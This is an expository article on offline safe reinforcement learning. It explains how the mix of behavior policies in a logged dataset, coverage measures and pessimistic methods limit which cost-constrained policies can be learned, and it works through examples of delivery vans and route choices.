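# How the mix of behavior policies in logged data limits which safe behavior can be learned

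## Logs, behavior policies and safety targets

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions from a fixed log of past decisions. The log might record trips by human drivers, treatments that doctors chose, or the movements of a robot under an older controller. The program does not try out any decisions itself. When the rule must also keep some harm within bounds, researchers call the subject offline safe, or constrained, reinforcement learning. Its central difficulty is that the log shows only the consequences of the decisions that were made. Who made those decisions, how cautious they were, and how much of the log each of them contributed therefore limit which safe rules a program can learn.

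### From a driving log to a Markov decision process

Suppose a delivery company's vans record every trip. Several times a second, the van's computer stores its speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the vehicles around it. Together, these measurements are a state. The driver's next movement of the wheel and pedals is an action, and a policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Both a driver and a language model count as policies in this sense. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The full sequence of states and actions in one trip is a trajectory. Each step has a reward, here the distance covered towards the destination, and the sum of rewards over a trip is its return.

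The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, a reward for each state and action, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the van got there. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the sensors record. If they do not register rain, the same braking in the same recorded state might stop the van in twenty metres on a dry day and thirty-five on a wet one, with nothing in the log to explain the difference.

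The usual way to improve a policy in such a model is trial and error, which on a public road would include driving badly to learn the consequences. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the Singapore Strait as a similar case. Ships there pass through narrow lanes and anchorages in dense traffic, and nobody can let a learning program experiment, though records of past voyages are available. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points to crop management and clinical tests, where the problem is delay, since the outcome of a decision may take years to appear and a bad policy could stay in use all that time. Learning from a log carries no risk during training, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The risk begins at deployment, when the policy is first used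 without ever having had a mistake corrected.

### Occupancy, and the log as a mixture

To compare what a log contains with what a new policy would do, one needs a description of behavior that ignores the order of events. Occupancy is that description: how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, give the usual definition for a policy $\pi$:

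$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(p_0 + \gamma\,p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \gamma^3 p_3 + \cdots\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later steps count for less, and the $(1-\gamma)$ in front makes the entries add up to 1. The expected discounted return is the sum of each entry times its reward, divided by $1-\gamma$. The same calculation works for any other number assigned to each state and action, including a measure of harm.

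Most logs come from several behavior policies, the term for the policies whose actions the log records. If policy $j$ produced $N_j$ of the $N$ recorded steps, its mixture weight is $w_j = N_j/N$. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, write the distribution of a step drawn at random from such a log as

$$d_0(s,a) = \sum_j w_j\, d_{\pi_j}(s)\,\pi_j(a\mid s)$$

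where $d_{\pi_j}(s)$ is how often policy $j$ visits state $s$. (They use long-run frequencies in place of discounted ones, but the averaging is the same.) So the log is a weighted average of occupancies. Chen and colleagues also show that, for estimating average reward, one can pool the steps and treat them as the work of a single "mixed policy", which in each state averages the habits of the policies that go there.

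That average can differ considerably from the mixture weights. Suppose a cautious driver produced 80% of the van log and a hurried driver 20%. The cautious driver leaves so much room that a short gap beside a lorry comes up in only 1% of their steps, compared with 10% of the hurried driver's. Cautious short-gap steps then make up 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 of the log, and hurried ones 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020. If the cautious driver always waits and the hurried one always merges, the log shows a merge in 0.020/0.028, or 71%, of short-gap steps. The hurried driver produced only a fifth of the log but supplies most of the evidence about short gaps, where a mistake does the most harm, and most of the behavior to imitate there.

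In logs built for research, the mixture of policies is stated explicitly. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (2026) describes three recipes. The first takes half the data from an expert policy and half from a policy at 30% to 50% of the expert's performance. The second combines four skill levels, from 10% up to expert, and the third pools data from ten snapshots of one policy in training. For safety work, the policies should also differ in how much harm they accept. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies under a range of harm limits on each of 38 simulated tasks and collected more than 75,000 trajectories, 9,000 of them from the MetaDrive driving simulator. They then removed trajectories that clustered around the same reward and harm, to keep the data diverse.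 The designers of such a benchmark partly choose its mixture weights, and a company's real log will seldom be so balanced.

### Adding a cost limit

Reward in the van example measures progress and is blind to near misses. One could subtract a penalty for each near miss, but then somebody has to decide beforehand how many metres of progress a near miss is worth. The constrained Markov decision process avoids this by recording harm as a separate number, the cost. Let the cost be 1 for every second a van spends closer to another vehicle than the safe distance, and 0 otherwise. The sum over a trip is the cost return. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)]$, among all the policies that satisfy

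$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $R$ its return, $C$ its cost return and $\kappa$ the cost limit. The company sets the tolerable level of harm, and the exchange rate between progress and near misses comes out of the calculation. Many algorithms do use a penalty internally, and adjust its size until the limit holds. Wachi and colleagues see this as one reason for the formulation's popularity: expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so the two combine easily.

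The $\mathbb{E}$ in the constraint denotes an average over trips, which is only one of the things people mean when they ask for a safe policy.

### Three safety targets

The constraint above is the *average target*: over many episodes, the mean cost return stays at or below the limit. A stricter demand, the *every-episode target*, requires that with probability 1 no single episode exceeds the limit:

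$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\,C(\tau)\le\kappa\,\right]=1$$

Wachi and colleagues group seven common formulations by whether they use expectations or probability-one conditions. They say the probability-one formulations usually lead to more safety but less reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how much a limit on average damage can differ from a limit on damage in every episode. An agent has one state and two actions. "Left" earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and keeps the agent in the same state, while "right" ends the episode. The damage limit is 5. Among policies that depend only on the current state, the best one under the average limit goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its mean damage is (5/6)/(1/6) = 5, exactly the limit. But an episode exceeds the limit whenever the agent goes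 left six times before it goes right, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. In about 13% of episodes, the damage is more than twice the limit. A policy that goes left five times and then right earns the same average reward and never exceeds the limit.

Both policies go left five times and right once per episode on average, so without discounting they have the same occupancy. Occupancy determines whether a policy meets the average target, but not whether it meets the every-episode one. The two policies differ because only the second keeps count of the damage so far. Castellano and colleagues prove that adding the remaining budget to the state is enough, in general, to recover the best policies under a probability-one limit. Without that count, the only policy in their example that satisfies the limit goes right at once and earns nothing.

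The targets are equivalent when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means zero in every episode, except for events of probability 0. Papers with "safe" in the title may use the word to mean different things. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires expected cost to equal 0, while *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes methods that permit a positive expected cost and restrict how far the new policy may depart from the behavior policy.

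Some promise a third thing, the *baseline target*: do no worse than the policy that produced the log. Laroche and colleagues state it in terms of expected return $\rho$ in the true environment, for a learned policy $\pi$ and a baseline $\pi_b$:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\zeta$ is a small tolerance and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Their method counts how often each action occurs in each state. The learned policy copies the baseline's probability for any action with a low count, and may shift probability among the other actions towards the one that looks best. Methods with this target can fall back on the baseline. For example, *SNPL* (2025) tests many candidate policies against safety requirements and returns the baseline if none passes. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) note in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement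 Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* that ordinary imitation can often reproduce the behavior policy, which makes it feasible to improve on that policy even where finding a near-optimal one would take an unmanageable amount of data.

The weakness is that the baseline may itself be unsafe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the guarantee concerns performance relative to a policy assumed to be safe, and does not ensure any minimum level of actual safety. That assumption is even weaker when the log is mixed. Suppose the cautious driver averages 2 units of cost per trip and the hurried driver 22, with trips of equal length. The mixed policy then averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 = 6. If the limit is 5, a learned policy could match the log in reward and cost and still break the limit, although four fifths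 of the trips came from a driver well within it. Conversely, a policy that averages 4 satisfies the limit but has twice the cautious driver's average cost.

### What a guarantee has to cover

The exact question is whether there is an algorithm that, given a log from some mix of behavior policies and no further interaction, returns with probability at least $1-\delta$ a policy that meets the chosen safety target and earns close to the highest reward that target allows. The reward requirement is necessary because a van that never leaves the depot meets every cost limit. The probability is over the randomness of the log, since another month of trips would have given different data. It is separate from any probability in the safety target. For example, if an algorithm guarantees "no violation in any episode" with 95% confidence, up to one log in twenty may still lead it to return a policy that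 commits violations.

The promise must also hold in every environment that fits the stated assumptions, and this condition matters most. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) explains that to show a target is reachable, one gives an algorithm that succeeds on every problem in the class with a reasonable amount of data, and to show it is out of reach, one finds problems in the class on which any algorithm must fail. Suppose no driver ever took a certain tunnel, which is fast and clear in one possible world but floods in another. Both worlds generate the same log, so an algorithm has no basis for acting differently in them. A policy that uses the tunnel is unsafe in the second world, and a policy that avoids it misses the best route in the first. The algorithm can still guarantee safety by keeping to known roads, but it can't guarantee the best safe policy.

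### Too little data, missing behavior, missing labels

A log can fall short in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

The first is *too little data*, where the log contains the relevant actions but not often enough to judge them. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound under which a probability estimated from $N$ observations lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ of the truth with confidence $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, fifty recorded merges give the chance of a near miss to within 19 percentage points, and five thousand give it to within 2. Guarantees for whole policies require far more data. Laroche and colleagues cite a formula for how many observations of every action in every state are enough for the policy that looks best in the data to be safe relative to the baseline. For a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95,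 returns between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 8 million observations of every action in every square. That is a worst-case figure, and practical methods need much less. More of the same data would help with this problem.

More data from the same drivers does not fix *missing behavior*. If nobody in the company ever merges into a short gap, ten more years of their logs will not show what happens when someone does. Theorists measure this problem with the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of a policy's occupancy to the log's, which is infinite when the policy does something absent from the log. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. The log may well lack the harmful behavior itself. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning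 Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies logs with no unsafe samples, in some cases supplemented by at most 100 unsafe transitions, and uses a description of the constraint to compensate. Learning about missing behavior requires data from drivers who behave differently or knowledge from outside the log.

*Missing labels or context* means that the log contains the right behavior but lacks some information about it. The log may lack per-step costs. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) works without them, using two weaker signals: judgments about which of two short segments is safer, and safe-or-unsafe verdicts on a limited number of whole trajectories. The log may also omit who was driving, or what the driver saw but the sensors did not. Chen and colleagues assume that the log does not identify the policy behind each step, and they still estimate average reward well because they need only the mixed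 policy. Omitting a driver's reason for braking is more serious, since it can make a sensible action look pointless.

It can be hard to tell from the rows alone which shortfall a dataset has. A year of trips with no recorded near misses might mean that every driver kept a safe distance, or that the distance sensor was broken.

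## Coverage: the overlap between logged and target behavior

How much a log can teach about a policy depends on how often the log contains what that policy would do. The previous section introduced the concentrability coefficient as a measure of this overlap. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it for a single policy $\pi$:

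$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{\mu^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_0(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu^{\pi}$ is the policy's occupancy, $d_0$ is the distribution of steps in the log, and 0/0 counts as 0. Both distributions sum to 1, so a coefficient of 1 means they are identical.

### The coefficient in a single decision

Suppose drivers at one junction choose between a bridge and a ring road, and the log records whether each trip arrived on time. The target policy always takes the bridge, but only 1% of the 10,000 recorded trips did. The bridge's share is 1 under the target policy and 0.01 in the log, so the coefficient $C^{\pi}$ is 100. Only the 100 bridge trips provide information about the target policy. For a yes/no outcome, the standard error of an average over 100 records is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, so the estimated share of on-time trips will typically be off by up to 5 percentage points. If all 10,000 trips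 had used the bridge, that error would be up to half a point. A log of $N$ records provides roughly as much information about the target policy as $N/C^{\pi}$ records collected under that policy.

With many decisions in a row, measuring coverage by how often the log contains the target's whole trajectories is far too demanding. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the example of a problem with one state and two actions, where the logging policy picks actions at random and the target always picks the first. Over 20 steps, only about one logged trajectory in a million (2²⁰) matches the target throughout, yet the target's action makes up half of all logged steps and the concentrability coefficient is just 2. Methods that reweight whole trajectories can need exponentially more data as the number of steps grows. Methods that work with single steps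 avoid this, but they rely on the Markov assumption.

### Two worlds with the same log

When the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee finding the best policy. The unused tunnel in the previous section shows why, and a single decision is enough to quantify the loss. Suppose the ring road has an average reward of 1/2, and the tunnel has a reward of 1 in world A and 0 in world B.

Since the log cannot tell the worlds apart, any algorithm chooses the tunnel with the same probability $p$ in both. Compared with the best choice in each world, its expected loss is

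$$\text{world A: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p), \qquad \text{world B: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,p .$$

The two losses add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. This holds for any number of records and any amount of computing power.

An action that the behavior policies rarely take can also be missing from the log by chance. An action taken 1% of the time is missing from a log of 100 records with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 records, that probability is negligible.

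An algorithm that keeps to the ring road still does as well as the best option in the log, and this weaker guarantee is achievable in general.

### Why pessimism competes with any covered policy

The obvious method, choosing the action with the best average in the log, does not provide that guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example where the best action always yields a reward of 1/2, while each of the others yields 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If ten of these other actions appear once each in the log, there is a 94% chance that at least one has a logged average of 1, and the method will choose it. They also prove that for every log size from 500 records up, there is a problem in which the method's reward is on average almost 0.3 below the best action's, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the best action makes up over 90% of the log.

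Pessimism corrects for this by subtracting a margin of error from each average. Let $\hat R(a)$ be the logged average for action $a$, and let $b(a)$ be a margin large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every true mean $R(a)$ lies within $b(a)$ of its average. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the Hoeffding margin from the previous section, widened so that it holds for all actions at once:

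$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $N(a)$ is how often the log contains $a$. The algorithm chooses the action $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound $R^-(a)=\hat R(a)-b(a)$. In the example above, suppose the best action appears 9,990 times. At 95% confidence its lower bound is about 0.48, while an action with a single lucky record has a lower bound of −0.74.

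The guarantee follows in one line. For any action $c$ that one might want to compete with,

$$R(c)-R(\hat a)\;\le\;R(c)-R^-(\hat a)\;\le\;R(c)-R^-(c)\;\le\;2\,b(c).$$

The first inequality holds because the chosen action's true mean is at least its lower bound. The second holds because that lower bound is at least as high as the lower bound of $c$. The last holds because the true mean of $c$ is at most $2b(c)$ above its lower bound. The result depends only on the margin for $c$, not on the uncertainty about any other action.

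Because this works for any $c$, the guarantee covers all the logged options at once and is tighter for those with more data. At the junction, the log has 100 bridge trips and 9,900 ring-road trips. With 95% confidence, the pessimistic choice is at most 0.30 worse than the bridge and at most 0.03 worse than the ring road. The guarantee holds for the logged actions even if the best action is missing from the log.

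The log's own mixed policy has a coefficient of 1, so it's always one of the well-covered competitors. Pessimism therefore comes close to the baseline target of doing no worse than the log. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that meets this target more directly. It picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a reference policy, where the worst case is taken over all environments that fit the data. The reference policy improves on itself by 0 in every environment, so the largest worst-case improvement can't be negative. If the true environment is in that set, the learned policy is never worse than the reference.

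When there are many steps, uncertainty about a later state has to count against the decisions that lead there. Rashidinejad and colleagues build it into value iteration, a standard method that calculates the value of each action from the values of the states that may follow:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow \hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow\max_a Q(s,a).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. The average reward $\hat r$ and the transition frequencies $\hat P$ come from the log. If few vans ever used a certain side street, the penalty on that street lowers the value of each turn that leads into it, so the policy tends to start avoiding the street several decisions in advance.

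### How much data pessimism needs

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove how quickly the loss of this method shrinks as the log grows. They assume a finite number $S$ of states, finitely many actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and $N$ records that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They also assume that some deterministic best policy has a finite coefficient, which they call $C^{\star}$. The loss is the gap in expected return between the best policy and the learned one, averaged over possible logs. Up to constants and logarithms, they show the following:

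| Problem | Loss of the pessimistic method is at most | No algorithm can guarantee a loss below |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one decision, $C^{\star}\ge 2$ | $\sqrt{C^{\star}/N}$ | $\sqrt{C^{\star}/N}$ |
| Several states, one decision | $\sqrt{S(C^{\star}-1)/N}+S/N$ | $\sqrt{S(C^{\star}-1)/N}+S/N$ |
| Many decisions, discount factor $\gamma \ge 0.5$ | $\sqrt{SC^{\star}/((1-\gamma)^5N)}$ | $\sqrt{S(C^{\star}-1)/((1-\gamma)^3N)}+S/((1-\gamma)^2N)$ |

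The lower bounds describe the worst case. Every algorithm loses at least that much on some problem with the given coefficient. In the first row, doubling the coefficient doubles the data needed for the same loss, and halving the loss takes four times the data. The term $S/N$ comes from states where the best action never appears in the log. It shrinks faster as the log grows, and dominates only when $C^{\star}$ is very close to 1.

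In the last row, the upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed don't match. For large coefficients, the upper bound is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 400 at a discount factor of 0.95. The bounds also differ for coefficients slightly above 1, where the lower bound depends on $C^{\star}-1$ and the upper bound on $C^{\star}$. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that pessimism is optimal in that range and that their analysis is too loose.

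### One covered policy or all of them

These results require coverage of a single policy. Earlier theory usually required *all-policy coverage*, a bound on the coefficient of every policy under consideration. A method without pessimism may pick a policy because it has overestimated that policy's value, and the resulting loss can be bounded only if the log covers the chosen policy. Nobody knows beforehand which policy the method will choose, so the safe assumption is that the log covers all of them.

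All-policy coverage is hard to achieve. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and even the best possible log has a coefficient of at least a million for some path. In the van example, all-policy coverage would require recording drivers who run red lights, because some policy does that. Single-policy coverage requires only that the log include what a good driver does. Che notes that single-policy coverage fits autonomous driving, where the data normally come from human drivers and so contain only the behavior those drivers showed.

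### Expert logs and exploratory logs

At one extreme, an expert produced the whole log, so $C^{\star}=1$ and behavior cloning, which imitates the logged actions, is enough. Its loss falls as $1/N$ because it goes wrong mainly in situations absent from the log. At the other extreme is an exploratory log, which contains every action in every state. Imitating it would be pointless, but a method can use it to compare actions by their consequences, with a loss that falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

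Most real logs lie somewhere in between. Rashidinejad and colleagues cite experiments in which methods that keep the new policy close to the logged one did better on nearly expert data, while methods that first build a model of the environment did better on randomly collected data. Someone who doesn't know how the log was collected therefore can't easily tell which kind of method to use.

An imitator can learn the wrong actions even from a log that is mostly expert. If there is only one state and the best action fills more than half of the log, choosing the most frequent action works very well, and its probability of error shrinks exponentially with $N$. This guarantee doesn't extend to several states. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any coefficient $C^{\star}$ between 1 and 2, there is a problem in which imitating the most frequent action in each state loses at least $C^{\star}-1$,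 however long the log. If $C^{\star}=1.1$, for example, the expert's actions may make up as little as 1/1.1, or 91%, of the log. The other 9% can all fall in the same tenth of the situations, where they just outnumber the expert's actions, so the imitator chooses the wrong action throughout that tenth. Similarly, in the short gaps in the van log, the hurried driver's merges outnumbered the cautious driver's waits.

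In problems with several states and one decision, pessimism works across the whole range of $C^{\star}$ without knowing its value. It matches the $1/N$ rate of imitation when the log is close to an expert's, and otherwise achieves the best possible rate for exploratory data. In the single-state problem, however, no setting of the penalty achieves the best possible rate both for $C^{\star}$ below 2 and for larger values.

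### The objection that worst-case ratios are too gloomy

*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) observes that offline methods often do far better in practice than these bounds suggest. One reason is that the coefficient is a maximum, so a single badly covered state can set its value even if the target policy rarely visits that state.

They prove a bound that weights each state and action by how often the best policy visits it. For $n$ logged episodes, the main part of the loss is at most about

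$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a}\mu_h^{\pi^{\star}}(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{h}(s,a)}{d_h(s,a)}}$$

where $\mu_h^{\pi^{\star}}$ and $d_h$ are the frequencies of a state and action at step $h$ under the best policy and in the log, and $\mathrm{Var}_h$ is the variance of the reward plus the value of the next state. Suppose the best policy spends 99% of its time in a common situation and 1% in a rare one that makes up only 0.01% of the log. The coefficient is 100. For a single decision, leaving out constants and setting the variance to 1, the worst-case formula $\sqrt{SC^{\star}/n}$ gives about $14/\sqrt n$. The weighted sum gives $0.99/\sqrt{0.9999}+0.01/\sqrt{0.0001}$, or about 2, so the loss is at most $2/\sqrt n$. Reaching the same accuracy takes about a fiftieth of the data.

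The main term also depends on variance, so it vanishes if actions have fully predictable consequences. The loss then falls as $1/n$, because a single observation of a step is enough to know its result. Yin and Wang also prove a matching lower bound for individual problems, so the formula describes how hard a particular problem is and not just the worst one in a class. The formula gives a much better guarantee when coverage is thin, but no guarantee when coverage is missing, because it divides by zero if the best policy takes an action that the log lacks.

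### Predicting unlogged actions from features

A broader version of the objection is that modern methods use models that generalize across states and actions. Someone who has seen vans follow at gaps of two and four seconds has a fair idea of what happens at three.

The simplest such model describes each state and action by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and predicts values as a weighted sum of them. What matters then is whether the log has enough variety to pin down the weights. Che pictures the records as dots in a plane. If they are spread out in all directions, the log determines both weights, but if they all lie on one line, it says nothing about the direction across that line. For linear models that meet some further conditions, Jiang and Xie show that the density ratio in the error bound can give way to

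$$C^{\text{feat}}_{\pi}=\bar\phi_{\pi}^{\top}\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\bar\phi_{\pi}$$

where $\bar\phi_{\pi}$ is the average feature list under the target policy and $\Sigma_D$ is the average of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the log.

Suppose the gap is two seconds in half of the logged steps and four seconds in the rest, and the features are the constant 1 and the gap minus 3. Then $\Sigma_D$ is the identity matrix, and the coefficient for a policy with average gap $g$ is $1+(g-3)^2$. A policy that always keeps three seconds has an infinite density ratio, because the log has no such step, but its feature coefficient is 1, so the log is as informative about this policy as one recorded entirely under it. For a one-second gap the coefficient is 5, and it grows as the average gap gets further from three seconds. If the log had contained only two-second gaps, $\Sigma_D$ would have no inverse, and nobody could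 estimate the effect of the gap.

The formula uses only the average features, so a policy that alternates between one and five seconds also gets a coefficient of 1. On a straight line, errors in the two directions cancel, so this is good enough for estimating the policy's overall return. Methods that penalize each state and action separately need the log to cover every direction the policy uses. By a stricter measure that Jiang and Xie also give, the alternating policy has a coefficient of 4.

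This works only if the line is straight. Suppose near misses happen in 6% of steps at a two-second gap and 2% at four seconds. The model then predicts 4% at three seconds and 8% at one. If the true rate at one second is 40%, because drivers no longer have time to react, the prediction is badly wrong, and more trips at the old gaps will not reveal the error. The two-worlds argument still applies, but assuming a straight line rules out one of the worlds in advance.

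### When covering the best policy is not enough

Generalizing over many steps adds a difficulty because most methods learn by bootstrapping, which means they fit the value of a step to the recorded reward plus their own current estimate for the next state. Errors in the estimates for later states therefore pass into those for earlier states. Jiang and Xie recall a classic result in which such a method diverges even with infinite data, perfect optimization and a one-feature model that can represent the true value function exactly.

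Two common assumptions concern which functions the model can represent. *Realizability* means that the model can represent the true value function. *Bellman completeness* means that applying one bootstrapping update to any function in the model produces a function that is also in the model. Adding functions to the model preserves realizability but can break completeness, because the model must also be able to represent the update of each added function.

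Feature coverage plus realizability for every policy does not guarantee that a reasonable amount of data is enough. Che reports a lower bound of order $(d/2)^H$ samples for $d$ features and $H$ steps, which is $10^{20}$ when both are 20. Replacing feature coverage with all-policy coverage doesn't guarantee it either. Even with a coefficient of at most 16 for every policy, the amount of data needed can grow with the cube root of the number of states. Che attributes this to records of states that no policy can reach, such as a cleaning robot that somebody placed on a shelf. These records distort the estimates, and the algorithm can't identify them. A reasonable amount of data is enough if the log consists of complete trajectories from a real policy, so it can matter whether a company stores whole trajectories or only shuffled single steps.

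A learned policy can outperform the behavior in its dataset. If the logged behavior includes a good and a bad action equally often, a pessimistic learner with enough data picks the good one and beats the log's average. Che also writes that no algorithm can outperform the behavior in the dataset. That holds under the assumption Che is discussing there, realizability alone, where one policy's return can't be used to infer another's.

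Jiang and Xie prove that single-policy coverage can be enough with large models. A pessimistic method competes with a covered policy if the model can represent every candidate policy's value function and is Bellman complete for the covered policy. The data needed grows with the coefficient and the logarithm of the model's size, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

But many popular methods estimate only the value function of the optimal policy, $Q^{\star}$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (Mao, 2023) gives a small example of how this can fail. Going right from the start leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. Going left leads to a middle state, and going left again leads to a state that gives a slightly higher reward forever. The higher reward exactly offsets the delay, so both routes are optimal. The log covers only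 the start and the right-hand state. A learner that goes left at the start maximizes $Q^{\star}$ there, but it reaches the middle state, where it has no data and may turn right, back to the start. If it does, it goes back and forth forever and gets no reward, although it made an optimal choice in every state the log covered.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, turn this kind of difficulty into a theorem. They construct a family of environments in which the model contains only four functions, $Q^{\star}$ is always one of them, Bellman completeness holds, and the coefficient of the best policy is at most 2. Even so, to bring the expected loss down to $\epsilon$, any algorithm needs a number of samples of at least order

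$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\min\left\{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}.$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best action. Because $|\mathcal S|$ can be arbitrarily large and $\Delta$ arbitrarily small, no fixed amount of data is enough for the whole family.

The construction starts with a choice between two actions, whose immediate rewards average 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. The better action leads, through one of a large group of intermediate states, to a final state B. The other leads through a second group to a final state A. In both final states the log contains only one action, $z$, which gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. Two other actions are available but never appear in the log. In A, one of them yields 1 and the other risks a reward of −2, but the log does not show which is which. An optimal policy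 would take the one that yields 1, so $Q^{\star}$ gives both groups of intermediate states the same value. For a learner that can rely only on $z$, however, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.

The learner must therefore find out which first action leads to B. It can compare the immediate rewards, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, or look for an intermediate state that appears in two records, once as the result of a first action and once on the way to a final state. With single-step records, such a match is unlikely before about $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ samples. Until then the learner can only guess, and it loses about 1/2 on average by guessing, however small Δ is. In simpler problems, it would lose only Δ by confusing two actions with nearly equal values. Complete trajectories don't solve the problem in general. Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for them, with $2^H$ as a third quantity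 in the minimum and a further division by a polynomial in $H$.

This result doesn't contradict the earlier guarantees. Rashidinejad and colleagues' guarantees allow the data requirement to grow with the number of states, which is enormous here. Jiang and Xie's guarantee requires a model that can represent the value of every candidate policy. The four functions can't represent the value of the policy that always ends with $z$, because that value differs between the two groups of intermediate states. The theorem rules out relying on $Q^{\star}$, completeness and coverage of the best policy alone.

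The effect of pessimism also depends on what it is applied to. Liu and colleagues compare two rules in a problem with actions $x$ and $y$ and two value functions that fit the data. The first function assigns 1 to $x$ and 0 to $y$; the second assigns 0.49 to $x$ and 0.51 to $y$. A common rule for $Q^{\star}$ methods assumes the function whose best action has the lower value, here the second, and acts optimally for it. It chooses $y$, which is worse than $x$ by 1 if the first function is true. The other rule judges each action by its lowest value under either function and chooses $x$, which is worse than $y$ by at most 0.02.

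Liu and colleagues identify three extra conditions, any one of which makes learning feasible again if the method can also estimate the values well enough. The first is that the best action is better than the others by a clear margin in every state. The second, for continuous actions, is that the value falls at a definite rate as the action moves away from the best one. The third is that the objective includes a penalty for departing from a given reference policy. The data requirement then grows only as $1/\epsilon^2$, but the guarantee concerns the best policy for the penalized objective. Mao warns that closeness to such a policy can mean little in some cases. If the penalty is heavy, that policy may be hardly better than the reference.

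## Why a cost limit is harder than a reward goal

A learner only has to rank policies correctly to maximize reward, but to respect a cost limit it also has to know how much harm each policy does in absolute terms. A log can therefore contain enough data to rank policies but far too little to estimate their harm.

### The same error in reward and in cost

Suppose the delivery company is choosing between three policies, and the limit is 5 units of cost per trip.

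| Policy | Distance per trip | True cost | Estimate 2 too low | Estimate 2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 km | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 50 km | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 60 km | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Policy B is the best policy within the limit. If every distance estimate is 10 km too high, B still beats A by 10 km, so the company correctly chooses B. If every cost estimate is 2 too low, C appears to meet the limit, so the company chooses it and exceeds the limit. If every cost estimate is 2 too high, only A appears to meet the limit, so the company chooses A and loses 10 km per trip.

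Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reward estimates can be far from the truth and still help, as long as they rank the actions correctly. Cost estimates must be compared with a fixed limit, so a small error near that limit can change whether a policy appears to meet it.

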